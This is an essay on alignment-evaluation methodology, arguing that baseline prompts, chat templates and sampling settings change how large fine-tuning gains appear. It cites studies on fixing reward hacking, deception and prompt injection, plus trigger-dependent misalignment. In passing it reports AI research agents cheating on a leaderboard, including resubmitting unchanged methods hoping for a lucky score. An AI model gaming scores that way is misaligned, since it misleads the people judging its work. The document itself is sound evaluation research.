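# How the effort spent on the comparison model changes claimed alignment gains

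## What a comparison between a trained and an untrained model measures

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on new data to change how it behaves. Developers use it to make models more honest, more helpful or less likely to assist with something dangerous, and many papers propose better methods for doing so. Most of these papers report success by scoring the model before and after training and crediting the difference to the training. This is sound if only the training differs between the two measurements, but with language models other things often differ too. A score depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, but also on the text that comes before the question, how the software generates the answer, and the program that grades it.

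The starting model is the model before the method under test is applied, and the trained model is the same model afterwards.

### Training and elicitation

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues text instead of replying to it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Instruction training repeats the prediction exercise on requests paired with good responses, after which the model answers that the capital is Paris. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce whole responses that human or AI judges rate higher. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable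 rewards, reinforces correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, mostly in mathematics and code.

The starting model in a comparison may have been through any of these stages or none. Some papers use "base" for whatever model they started with, so the word can be misleading.

Elicitation is anything a tester does to draw a behaviour out of a model without changing its weights. The most common tool is the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples before the question. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got assistant-like behaviour out of a model with no assistant training by showing it 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all. Chat models are also designed for input in a chat template,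 a set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one according to its sampling settings. Temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely candidate, and top-p excludes the unlikely ones. These settings also affect safety scores. In tests of whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict from a single run with the verdict from five runs. The two verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

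Scaffolding is code around the model that gives it tools, several attempts or a way to check its work. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers scaffolds and prompts together, but for a different purpose, which is to find out what dangerous things a model can do. It cites research estimating that such techniques help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

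These effects matter because they are not always small compared with the gains that papers report. Lambert writes that changing the prompt format can take a model from 60% to near zero on a test. For comparison, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 found that scores from repeated runs with everything held constant mostly had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points.

### The gain and its two parts

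Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation e, on a fixed test with a fixed scoring program. A reported gain is then

gain = S(trained model, e1) − S(starting model, e0)

where e1 and e0 are whatever prompts, examples, settings and scaffolding each model received. Adding and subtracting the starting model's score under e1 splits the gain in two:

gain = [S(trained model, e1) − S(starting model, e1)] + [S(starting model, e1) − S(starting model, e0)]

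The first bracket measures the effect of training, because the weights change while the elicitation stays the same. The second bracket measures what the starting model would have gained, without any training, from being tested the way the trained model was. It is zero only if e1 and e0 are the same or happen to work equally well on the starting model.

Suppose researchers train a model to be more honest. They score its honesty from 0 to 100 before and after training, both with and without a good system prompt.

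| | Default prompt | Good system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 60 |
| Trained model | 70 | 75 |

The starting model scores 40 with the benchmark's standard prompt and settings, and this is the default baseline. Its score of 60 is the prompted baseline. Four differences between scores in this table are useful, each for answering a different question.

| Contrast | Points | The question it bears on |
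|---|---|---|
| Trained, default − starting, default (70 − 40) | 30 | How much better off is someone who uses the model as it comes? |
| Starting, prompted − starting, default (60 − 40) | 20 | How much does the prompt achieve with no training? |
| Trained, default − starting, prompted (70 − 60) | 10 | Does training beat the prompt as a replacement for it? |
| Trained, prompted − starting, prompted (75 − 60) | 15 | What does training add for someone who will use the prompt anyway? |

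A careless comparison of the trained model with the prompt against the starting model without it would give a difference of 35 points. The formula above counts the prompt first, so it attributes 20 of those points to the prompt and 15 to training. If training is counted first instead, it accounts for 30 points and the prompt for 5. Both splits are correct. They differ because the effects of the prompt and the training overlap, so the prompt is worth 20 points on the starting model but only 5 on the trained one. The effect of training therefore has no single value in this example, and a figure for it means little unless the author says which elicitation it holds under.

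Real studies seldom fill in all four cells. One that does is by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, who took 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a counterpart with instruction and preference training, and measured how well each predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion and similar games. With each model in its usual format, plain text for the base model and a chat template for the other, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. That comparison mixes weights with format. So they also ran both models on plain text, where the ratio was 5.0 to 1, and both in the chat template, where it was 5.3 to 1. The base models' lead therefore does not depend on format, though the lopsidedness of the original count partly may. (These are counts of wins,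 which cannot be divided into portions the way points can.)

### When the same settings are not the same help

Holding e fixed removes the second bracket, but it does not guarantee that the two models got equal help, because a single setting can suit one of them better.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 500 multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. With a scoring program that accepted only answers inside a typeset box, accuracy rose by 30.6 points. With a second program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, it rose by only 9.8 points on the same outputs. Each comparison used the same prompt and scorer for both models. The other 20.8 points appeared because the trained model put more of its answers in the box. That is in a sense a real effect of training, but nobody reading "accuracy rose by 30.6 points" would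 expect the figure to include a change in where the answers were written.

The prompt can bias the comparison in the same way. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared a support chatbot fine-tuned on brief replies with the model it came from, running both under one system prompt that asked for practical help and concise answers. The paper acknowledges that the fine-tuned model may have followed those instructions more closely, in which case the prompt accounts for some of the difference between the two. It suggests varying the prompt while holding the model fixed, which would fill in the missing column of the table.

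There are other ways to make the comparison fair. For its tests of base models, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) averaged each score over several prompts and both orders of the answer options, because these models' results depend heavily on wording. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends finding the best temperature for each model and comparing the models at those temperatures. Under that rule, e1 and e0 may well be different settings, but the search for them is equally thorough. This is the idea behind a matched budget, in which both models get the same elicitation effort, measured in prompts tried, examples, labels, computing and staff time. For most alignment methods, a matched budget seems fairer than identical wording, though it is harder to check from a published paper.

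### Gains as shares of a distance

Many papers report a fraction in place of a difference in points, and the choice of baseline enters a fraction twice. Headroom closed is the share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score that a method covers:

headroom closed = (trained score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applies this measure to training methods that AI agents devised to address ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The baseline is the untrained model's measured score. A value of 1 means the trained model reached the best possible score, 0 means it scored the same as the untrained model, and a negative value means it scored worse.

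In the invented example, the trained model closes (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 50%, of the headroom above the default baseline. Against the prompted baseline, the same model closes (70 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 25%. If both models get the prompt, the figure is (75 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 37.5%. Moving from the default to the prompted baseline cuts the gain in points by two thirds, from 30 to 10, but cuts the percentage of headroom closed by only half, because a higher baseline leaves less headroom. A reader who has only the percentage needs the baseline score to calculate the gain in points.

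Performance gap recovered, or PGR, has a similar form and a different baseline. It comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who were studying how people might supervise models more capable than themselves and let a small model stand in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on golden labels, meaning labels taken as correct, and had it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels, and separately fine-tuned the large model on golden labels to get a ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the measure out as

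PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

where the weak score is the small teacher's and the weak-to-strong score is that of the large model trained on the teacher's labels. PGR is 0 if the large model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with golden labels. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks by plain fine-tuning, and nearly 80% with an added term that rewarded confident predictions.

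Neither end of that scale is the large model's score before fine-tuning, so PGR can be well above zero even if fine-tuning did little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 75, for a PGR of 0.75. If the large model would have scored 72 from a good prompt alone, the prompt accounts for 0.6 of that PGR and fine-tuning on the weak labels added 0.15. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, allow for this by including a baseline with no fine-tuning and a heavily optimised prompt. PGR also rises if the ceiling model is poorly trained. With a ceiling of 77, the same student would have a PGR of 0.88.

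### Too little help and too much

A gain is inflated, or overstated, when the baseline got too little help. It is deflated, or understated, when the baseline got information it should not have had or help that the trained model did not get.

If the 15-point gap between the two prompted models is the reference, the 35 points from the careless comparison are inflated by 20, and the 10-point gap between the trained model without the prompt and the starting model with it is deflated by 5. Giving the starting model information it should not have also deflates the gain, and this is harder to spot in a table of scores. It happens when someone picks the starting model's prompt by trying fifty on the test questions, or when the prompt contains golden labels although the method under test is supposed to work without any.

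The figure of 30 is harder to interpret. Both models ran on the default prompt, so by the formula they differ only in training. The figure is still inflated if the default prompt was already "too little help". Whether it was depends on what the comparison is for, and researchers have given three main answers.

One answer is to compare the trained model with the starting model as it comes, as Chen and colleagues do, which makes the gain in the example 30 points. Another is to require the trained model to beat a well-prompted starting model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model already had it. The third is that prompting cannot replace training even where the scores match, because training may instil behaviour that carries over to new domains and holds up under adversarial pressure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues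 (2026) report that their training did this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*.

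## The case for comparing with the starting model as it comes

The simplest way to find out what training did to a model is to run the old and new weights through the same test and change nothing else. If the starting model were given a special prompt, the difference between the scores would no longer show the effect of training alone.

A fixed default also takes a choice away from the analyst. Whoever writes the prompt for a prompted baseline usually has a stake in the result. The inventor of a training method could stop after one careless prompt, while a critic could try fifty and keep the one that does best on the test questions. Readers would see a single baseline score either way. The benchmark's standard prompt was written by someone else, normally before the method existed, and using it lets readers compare results from different papers.

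Another argument for using the starting model as it comes is that most users will never write an instruction to be honest. Such an instruction is also an alignment method with its own drawbacks. It takes up space in the prompt and may make the model refuse or hedge more often. On this view, the prompted model is a competitor to the trained model, not a baseline for it. That classification seems right to me, but it is a reason to give the prompted model its own row in the table rather than leave it out.

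### Ten alignment failures and an untrained baseline

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, published a large study that relies on this kind of baseline. For each of ten alignment failures, they ran five AI agents in parallel for up to 48 hours, using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, picked a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the score with all five agents. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark questions.

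Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each, so a method that left any benchmark at or below its baseline scored zero overall. Another benchmark, hidden from the agents, tested whether the improvement carried over to a new dataset, format or set of scenarios. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents conversations meant to bring out the bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst thing the tested model does, from 1 (safe) to 10. They disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

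| Failure | Starting model | Methods tried | Headroom closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
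| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims a source does not support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also appeared on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the Petri audits.

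For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained the same models with them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. But the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that taking the best attempt biases the agents' figure upwards and that they do not regard the contest between people and agents as a direct comparison.

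The size of the agents' lead depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. In Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, averaged over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. The summary also puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of the best human proposal. That is a relative lead, consistent with the 82% and 68% in the study's chart, which are 14 points apart. The agents had many attempts with feedback, while the humans had one attempt without it. A default baseline can create the same kind of imbalance between a trained model and an untrained one.

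### The missing prompt

Every safety baseline is the untrained model's score on the benchmark's own prompt. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test the untrained model with a helpful instruction, worked examples or scaffolding.

The omission is odd because some of the training methods start from a prompt. The best human idea for reducing deception, reproduced in an appendix, has the model answer questions under a short honesty instruction, then trains it to give the same answers without the instruction. The obvious control is the untrained model with the instruction left in. The researcher who proposed the idea cites evidence that such a prompt works. In the paper that introduced MASK, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues use for deception, an honesty system prompt raised honesty by 8.8 to 12.2 points.

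If the untrained model scores 50% on a benchmark, a 12-point gain from a prompt like that would be about a quarter of the possible improvement. That is well below the 82% for deception but close to the 26% for sycophancy. (Gemma-2-2B may respond to the instruction more or less than the models in the MASK paper did.) So I expect the largest gains in the table would remain if the untrained model were given a decent prompt, but I am not confident that the smallest would.

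The geometric mean makes the smaller figures more fragile than they look. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall figure was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third. If a sentence of instruction made the untrained model do better than the trained one on that third benchmark, the overall score against the prompted baseline would be zero, whatever happened on the other two.

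An earlier project from the same fellowship programme ran the missing comparison. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that generates training data for a given safety failure and fine-tunes a model on it. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried prompting the model without fine-tuning it, either with 20 examples or with detailed instructions written by an optimiser. On question types absent from the training data, the fine-tuned model failed 5.3% of the time and the model with 20 examples failed 35% of the time. The fine-tuned model was also less likely to resist a user who was right (1.1% against 2.3%).

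This is decent evidence that training can beat examples in the prompt on sycophancy, the failure where Chen and colleagues' gain is smallest. It is weaker evidence about prompting in general. The optimised instructions did better than the examples, but Zhang and colleagues say only that they reduced failures "by more than 25%", which could mean a quarter fewer failures or a drop of 25 percentage points. If it means percentage points, the best prompt would have come close to the trained model. The fine-tuning agent also got 30 rounds of tuning in the main experiments, while each prompting strategy got five trials.

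### Choosing low starting scores and high finishing scores

For each failure, Chen and colleagues considered only models that scored between 5% and 90% on every benchmark, and chose the one with the most room to improve. This is sensible, because somebody fixing an alignment failure works on a model that has it, and a benchmark can't show progress if the model has no room to improve on it, but choosing models this way affects what the percentages mean.

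A model can score low under the standard prompt because it has a bad disposition or because the prompt suits it badly. Choosing the lowest scorer favours both kinds of model, and a better prompt would help the second kind most. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this by reading about 25 responses per benchmark, to check that it brought out the behaviour in question and not a misunderstanding of the task, and by setting a 5% floor to exclude models that lacked the ability altogether. Neither step shows what the model would do if simply asked to behave well. Choosing the lowest scorer also means that the results describe favourable cases, since a model that already scores 85% might gain much less from the same method.

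The best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods each answered about half the questions correctly on a 200-question test, chance alone would put the top score around nine points above the method's true level. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the study's score combines several benchmarks and the methods face the same questions. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

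The hidden benchmark addresses this problem well, because a method that led the table by luck would not be expected to be as lucky on new questions. Petri is a further check, because nobody used its scores to pick the winners. The audits suggest that the headline percentages overstate the gains from some of the methods. On deception, the winning method closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks but only brought the Petri score down from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well in the audit. The two measures agree much better on prompt injection, where the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

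Using several benchmarks for each failure also helped. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 71% of the headroom there, but 2% on a second benchmark and less than nothing on a third. (It did close 69% on the benchmark reserved for the final test, so the failure to carry over was not complete.)

All these safeguards keep the trained model from looking better than it is. But the hidden benchmark and the Petri audits compare it with the same unprompted model, so the untrained model can still look worse than it is.

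### What the training cost

Anthropic's summary of the study describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues' appendix shows that scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The capability check didn't flag these drops because, with 200 questions, it reliably detects only drops bigger than about 11 to 13 points. Mathematics scores also fell, by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and 5 in the social-bias run. General knowledge scores mostly held steady.

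The loss in instruction-following matters for the choice of baseline because a model that follows instructions less well may also benefit less from a system prompt. Combining training and prompting might then help less than the sum of their separate benefits. We can't tell whether this happens without scores for the prompted models.

A safety score can also hide over-refusal. In a follow-up on the larger model GLM-4-32B, the agents had to improve ten kinds of safety at once, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on their combined measure, but they rejected it for refusing too much. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Comparing with the untrained model as it comes worked well here, because the question was whether the new model had become less helpful than the old one.

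### No setting is neutral

The main objection to the default baseline is that "the model as it comes" is not well defined. Some prompt always comes before the question, and it can affect the model's behaviour even if nobody chose it deliberately.

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, shows how badly fine-tuning a comparison model can go wrong. A researcher was studying conditional misalignment, where a model behaves badly only when the prompt contains a cue connected with its training. As a control, the researcher fine-tuned the model on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, expecting it to remain well behaved. In early tests without a special prompt, the control gave misaligned answers 4.65% of the time. Medical system prompts, which the researcher had written to provoke bad behaviour in a related model, lowered the rate to about 1%.

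The chat template was the cause. If the user supplies no system prompt, the template for Qwen2.5 silently inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." That text was in all 10,000 training examples and in every test the researcher thought was clean, so the supposed control condition was the one containing the trigger.

The researcher then tested the model on 26 questions with and without the sentence about Qwen and Alibaba. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the sentence and 2.1% without, while the starting model gave none in 650 answers under either prompt. Two more training runs produced similar gaps. The effect is small, and part of it comes from excluding incoherent answers, which the sentence made more common. Counting every answer shrinks the gap to 1.7 points. But either prompt could reasonably be called the default,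 and the measured effect of training is more than twice as large under one as under the other. Testing the starting model more carefully would not have revealed this problem, because the sentence made no difference until after fine-tuning.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports a related effect in experiments on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with a different generic one substantially lowered the measured misalignment. Someone testing a treatment for emergent misalignment could therefore mistake a drop caused by the change of system prompt for an effect of the treatment. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

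Defaults also change between model generations. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, many models come with a default system prompt, as Qwen2.5 did, but Qwen3 does not. Qwen's documentation confirms that there has been none since Qwen3. Two papers that both test "Qwen with default settings" may therefore have used different prompts. The Qwen2.5 template also weakens the argument that users will never apply a special prompt, since the developer can put one in the template for every user who doesn't change it.

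Even Chen and colleagues do some elicitation in their baselines. For the mathematics test, they let the models reason step by step, because asking for the answer alone "collapses accuracy" in models this small and would have made the capability check useless. Adapting the prompt was a sound way to bring out what the untrained model could do in mathematics, but they did nothing comparable for honesty.

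A defender of the default can reply that it doesn't have to be neutral, as long as it is the same for both models and was fixed before anyone saw the results, by someone with no stake in them. I think this is reasonable, provided that the researchers publish the exact text that reached the model, including anything the template added, rather than just reporting "no system prompt".

### What the comparison can settle

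If that condition is met, a default baseline can show that a person who runs the new weights in the stated setting will get better behaviour than with the old ones. It is also good enough for ranking training methods on a single benchmark, because the method with the higher score closes more headroom whatever the baseline is. (With a geometric mean over several benchmarks, changing the baseline can change the ranking.) Chen and colleagues mostly needed this kind of comparison, because they wanted to know whether AI agents can find training methods that work and how those methods compare with people's ideas. A missing prompt affects both sides of that comparison.

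Comparing with the starting model as it comes cannot show that the training was necessary. A one-sentence instruction might have matched the 26% for sycophancy and, less plausibly, the 82% for deception. A company that writes its own system prompt and is deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning mainly needs to know whether prompting would do as well, and finding out requires testing the starting model with a prompt.

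## The case for requiring a trained model to beat a well-prompted one

A prompt takes little effort to write, and anyone can remove it. If a paragraph of instructions makes the starting model as honest as the trained one, the experiment has shown no benefit from training except the convenience of leaving the paragraph out. On this view, a training method must at least beat the best easily written prompt before anyone credits it with a gain. In the invented honesty example, training would get credit for 10 points instead of 30, or 15 if the trained model may also use the prompt. Chandak and colleagues apply the same standard to reinforcement learning, asking that it beat few-shot prompting.

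One argument for the requirement is that a prompt changes no weights, so the weights must already have made possible whatever behaviour it brings out. A paper that says its training made a model honest normally implies that the model lacked something before, and a successful prompt is evidence against that. Another argument is that prompting may be cheaper than training. The two arguments don't always apply together. A prompt long enough to contain the answers might show that a model can write them, but it would not be a cheap alternative to training.

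### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

The idea gained force in 2023, when the LIMA project fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples and got a capable assistant. The LIMA paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style of answer to give. If that is right, a prompt might produce the same style just as well.

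In late 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues studied which words alignment training changes (*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*). They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base version ranked each word or word fragment the chat version chose. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The two versions disagreed most often near the start of an answer, and mainly on words like "However", "cannot" and "Remember", which set a tone or introduce a warning. This test favours the base model because at every step it continues text the chat model has already written, and a model that can continue a helpful answer may still be unable to start one.

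Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment") to get the base model started. It is 671 words long and consists of a system prompt adapted from Llama 2's and three fixed examples. The example answers imitate ChatGPT's style. They take up the question in a friendly way, use a numbered list where that suits the topic, and end with a summary. One example is about renewable energy, and another asks the model to play a detective questioning a suspect. The third demonstrates safe behaviour, which the prompt also includes instructions for. In it, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

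They tested it on 800 ordinary and 200 harmful requests from existing datasets. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the harmful requests for safety. Human annotators who compared pairs of answers agreed with the AI judges 87.8% of the time. The table gives the average over all six ratings.

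| Model | Base model, plain template | Base model with URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (instruction training), 4.47 (with preference training) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (instruction training) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with preference training) |

Instruction and preference training improved Llama-2-7B by 1.57 points over the bare base model but by only 0.14 points over the prompted base model, a 91% smaller gain. The other two base models scored higher when prompted than after training.

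Most of the improvement came from the style of the examples. Three plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only from 2.90 to 3.18. Three examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000 because their questions resembled the user's raised it to 3.72. A researcher who prompted the baseline with the plain examples would have measured a 1.29-point gain from training, and could have said in good faith that the trained model had beaten a prompted one.

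GPT-4 may give higher scores to answers just because they are written as friendly numbered lists, and the URIAL examples are full of such lists. Rating six qualities separately reduces this bias but does not remove it. The result does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of examples, since a different set of three scored 4.64 on Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they thought might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

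### What a second benchmark found

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more base models and to MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the requests in the original URIAL test. MT-Bench consists of two-part conversations in which GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10.

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, fine-tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, fine-tuned |
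|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

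The fine-tuned version had the higher overall score in all nine pairs. On average, URIAL trailed by 0.84 points on first replies and 2.04 on second replies. URIAL won on first replies only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both from the original study. Most of the URIAL scores come from the URIAL project's own repository, so critics' clumsy use of the prompt cannot explain the gap.

The prompt caused part of the large deficit on second replies. Each URIAL example contains a single exchange, so the model sees no example of how to answer a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's own examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples and added a separately labelled group of three two-exchange examples, the score rose to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the fine-tuned version. Changing the prompt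 therefore closed more than half of the original 2.42-point gap.

The sampling settings mattered too. The URIAL code sets the temperature to 0 and penalises repeated words. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies with no examples or instructions at all, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The bare base model's score depended heavily on temperature, while the fine-tuned model's hardly moved. Testing both at a temperature that suits only the fine-tuned model would therefore make instruction training look much more valuable. (Temperature does not explain the improvement that Lin and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B, because they used 0 for every method.)

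To see whether better prompting could close the gap, Zhao and colleagues added examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. First-reply scores rose with the number of examples and levelled off between 10 and 30, although Llama-3.1-8B could fit more than 200. Selecting examples worked better than adding more. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example after URIAL's three, kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. With all six, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 after fine-tuning. Mistral-7B v0.2 did best with four examples, which raised its score from 7.00 to 7.52, compared with 8.06 after fine-tuning.

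That leaves a gap of about half a point on first replies. The true gap could be larger, because the search picked examples by their scores on the test questions, though a different judge gave the final scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that the search did not use, the six-example prompt improved Llama-3.1-8B's win rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%. The gap could also be smaller, since the search tried only 100 candidates and Zhao and colleagues expect a bigger search to find better prompts.

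Adding examples can also make a baseline worse. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B with three questions without their answers cut its score from 6.25 to 4.48, and prompting it with six examples in which each answer was paired with the wrong question cut it to 2.13. So it isn't enough for a paper to report that it included a few-shot baseline.

The official fine-tuned models were trained on far more data than a prompt can hold, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning with equal numbers of examples. With up to 50 SkillMix examples, the two methods gave Mistral-7B v0.2 almost the same first-reply scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. So for a single answer of the kind the examples illustrate, a few dozen examples help about as much in a prompt as in training. On second replies, however,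 fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though the examples contained no second replies.

### Hints, rewordings and worked examples

Two models can get similar ratings for quite different answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes a stricter test, which checks whether a prompted base model can reproduce what its chat version would have written. With URIAL alone, Llama-2-7B scored 4.00 for helpfulness on 434 questions about disputed topics, compared with 2.21 for the bare base model and 4.78 for the chat model.

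The researchers then replaced the human-written answers in the base model's prompt examples with the chat model's own. In some versions, they also chose examples whose questions resembled the one being asked. The most successful prompt included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to that question. They measured the similarity of two answers as the fraction of their combined word stems that appeared in both. On 50 open-ended questions, the prompted base model's answers scored 0.33 when compared with the chat model's, while pairs of answers from the chat model averaged 0.34. On the disputed topics, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

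This is good evidence that the base model could already write such answers, but weak evidence that a prompt could have replaced the training, because writing the summary requires the trained model's answer. A fair prompted baseline would have to do without the summaries. The measure also takes the closest of five samples from the base model, which fits poorly with the paper's principle that a model has a capacity if a prompt can evoke it consistently. Both base models had only about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

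Sometimes no reasonable prompt removes the difference. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people's decisions in games better than their chat counterparts did, and they tested 13 further wordings of the task, such as asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to answer as an outside observer or a selfish person. Under all the changes of framing and role, the base models still won between 92% and 97% of comparisons. A difference that persists across so many wordings very probably comes from the weights. In this case training had made the models worse at the task, and prompting did not restore the lost performance.

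In mathematics, changing the prompt could change which model looked better. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues tested base and instruction-trained models of 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples, the base models were far ahead, by 33 percentage points for Llama-3-70B and 31 for Kimi-K2. With eight worked examples, the two groups were about level, although the largest base models still led by one to four points.

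The examples raised the base version of Llama-3-70B only from 90.8% to 95.4%, but they raised the instruction-trained version from about 58% to 91.5%. In this case the trained model had received too little help, and anyone who tested only without examples could have concluded that instruction training badly damages mathematical ability.

The size of the base models' original lead is hard to interpret. Munjal and colleagues gave the base models a special decoding method that begins each attempt with a different first word, while the instruction-trained models sampled in the usual way. Varied openings make it more likely that at least one attempt in 20 succeeds. They left testing both with the same decoding method to future work. This difference alone cannot explain why the lead shrank when they added the examples, because the decoding methods stayed the same. The lead also depended on the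 scoring program. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another.

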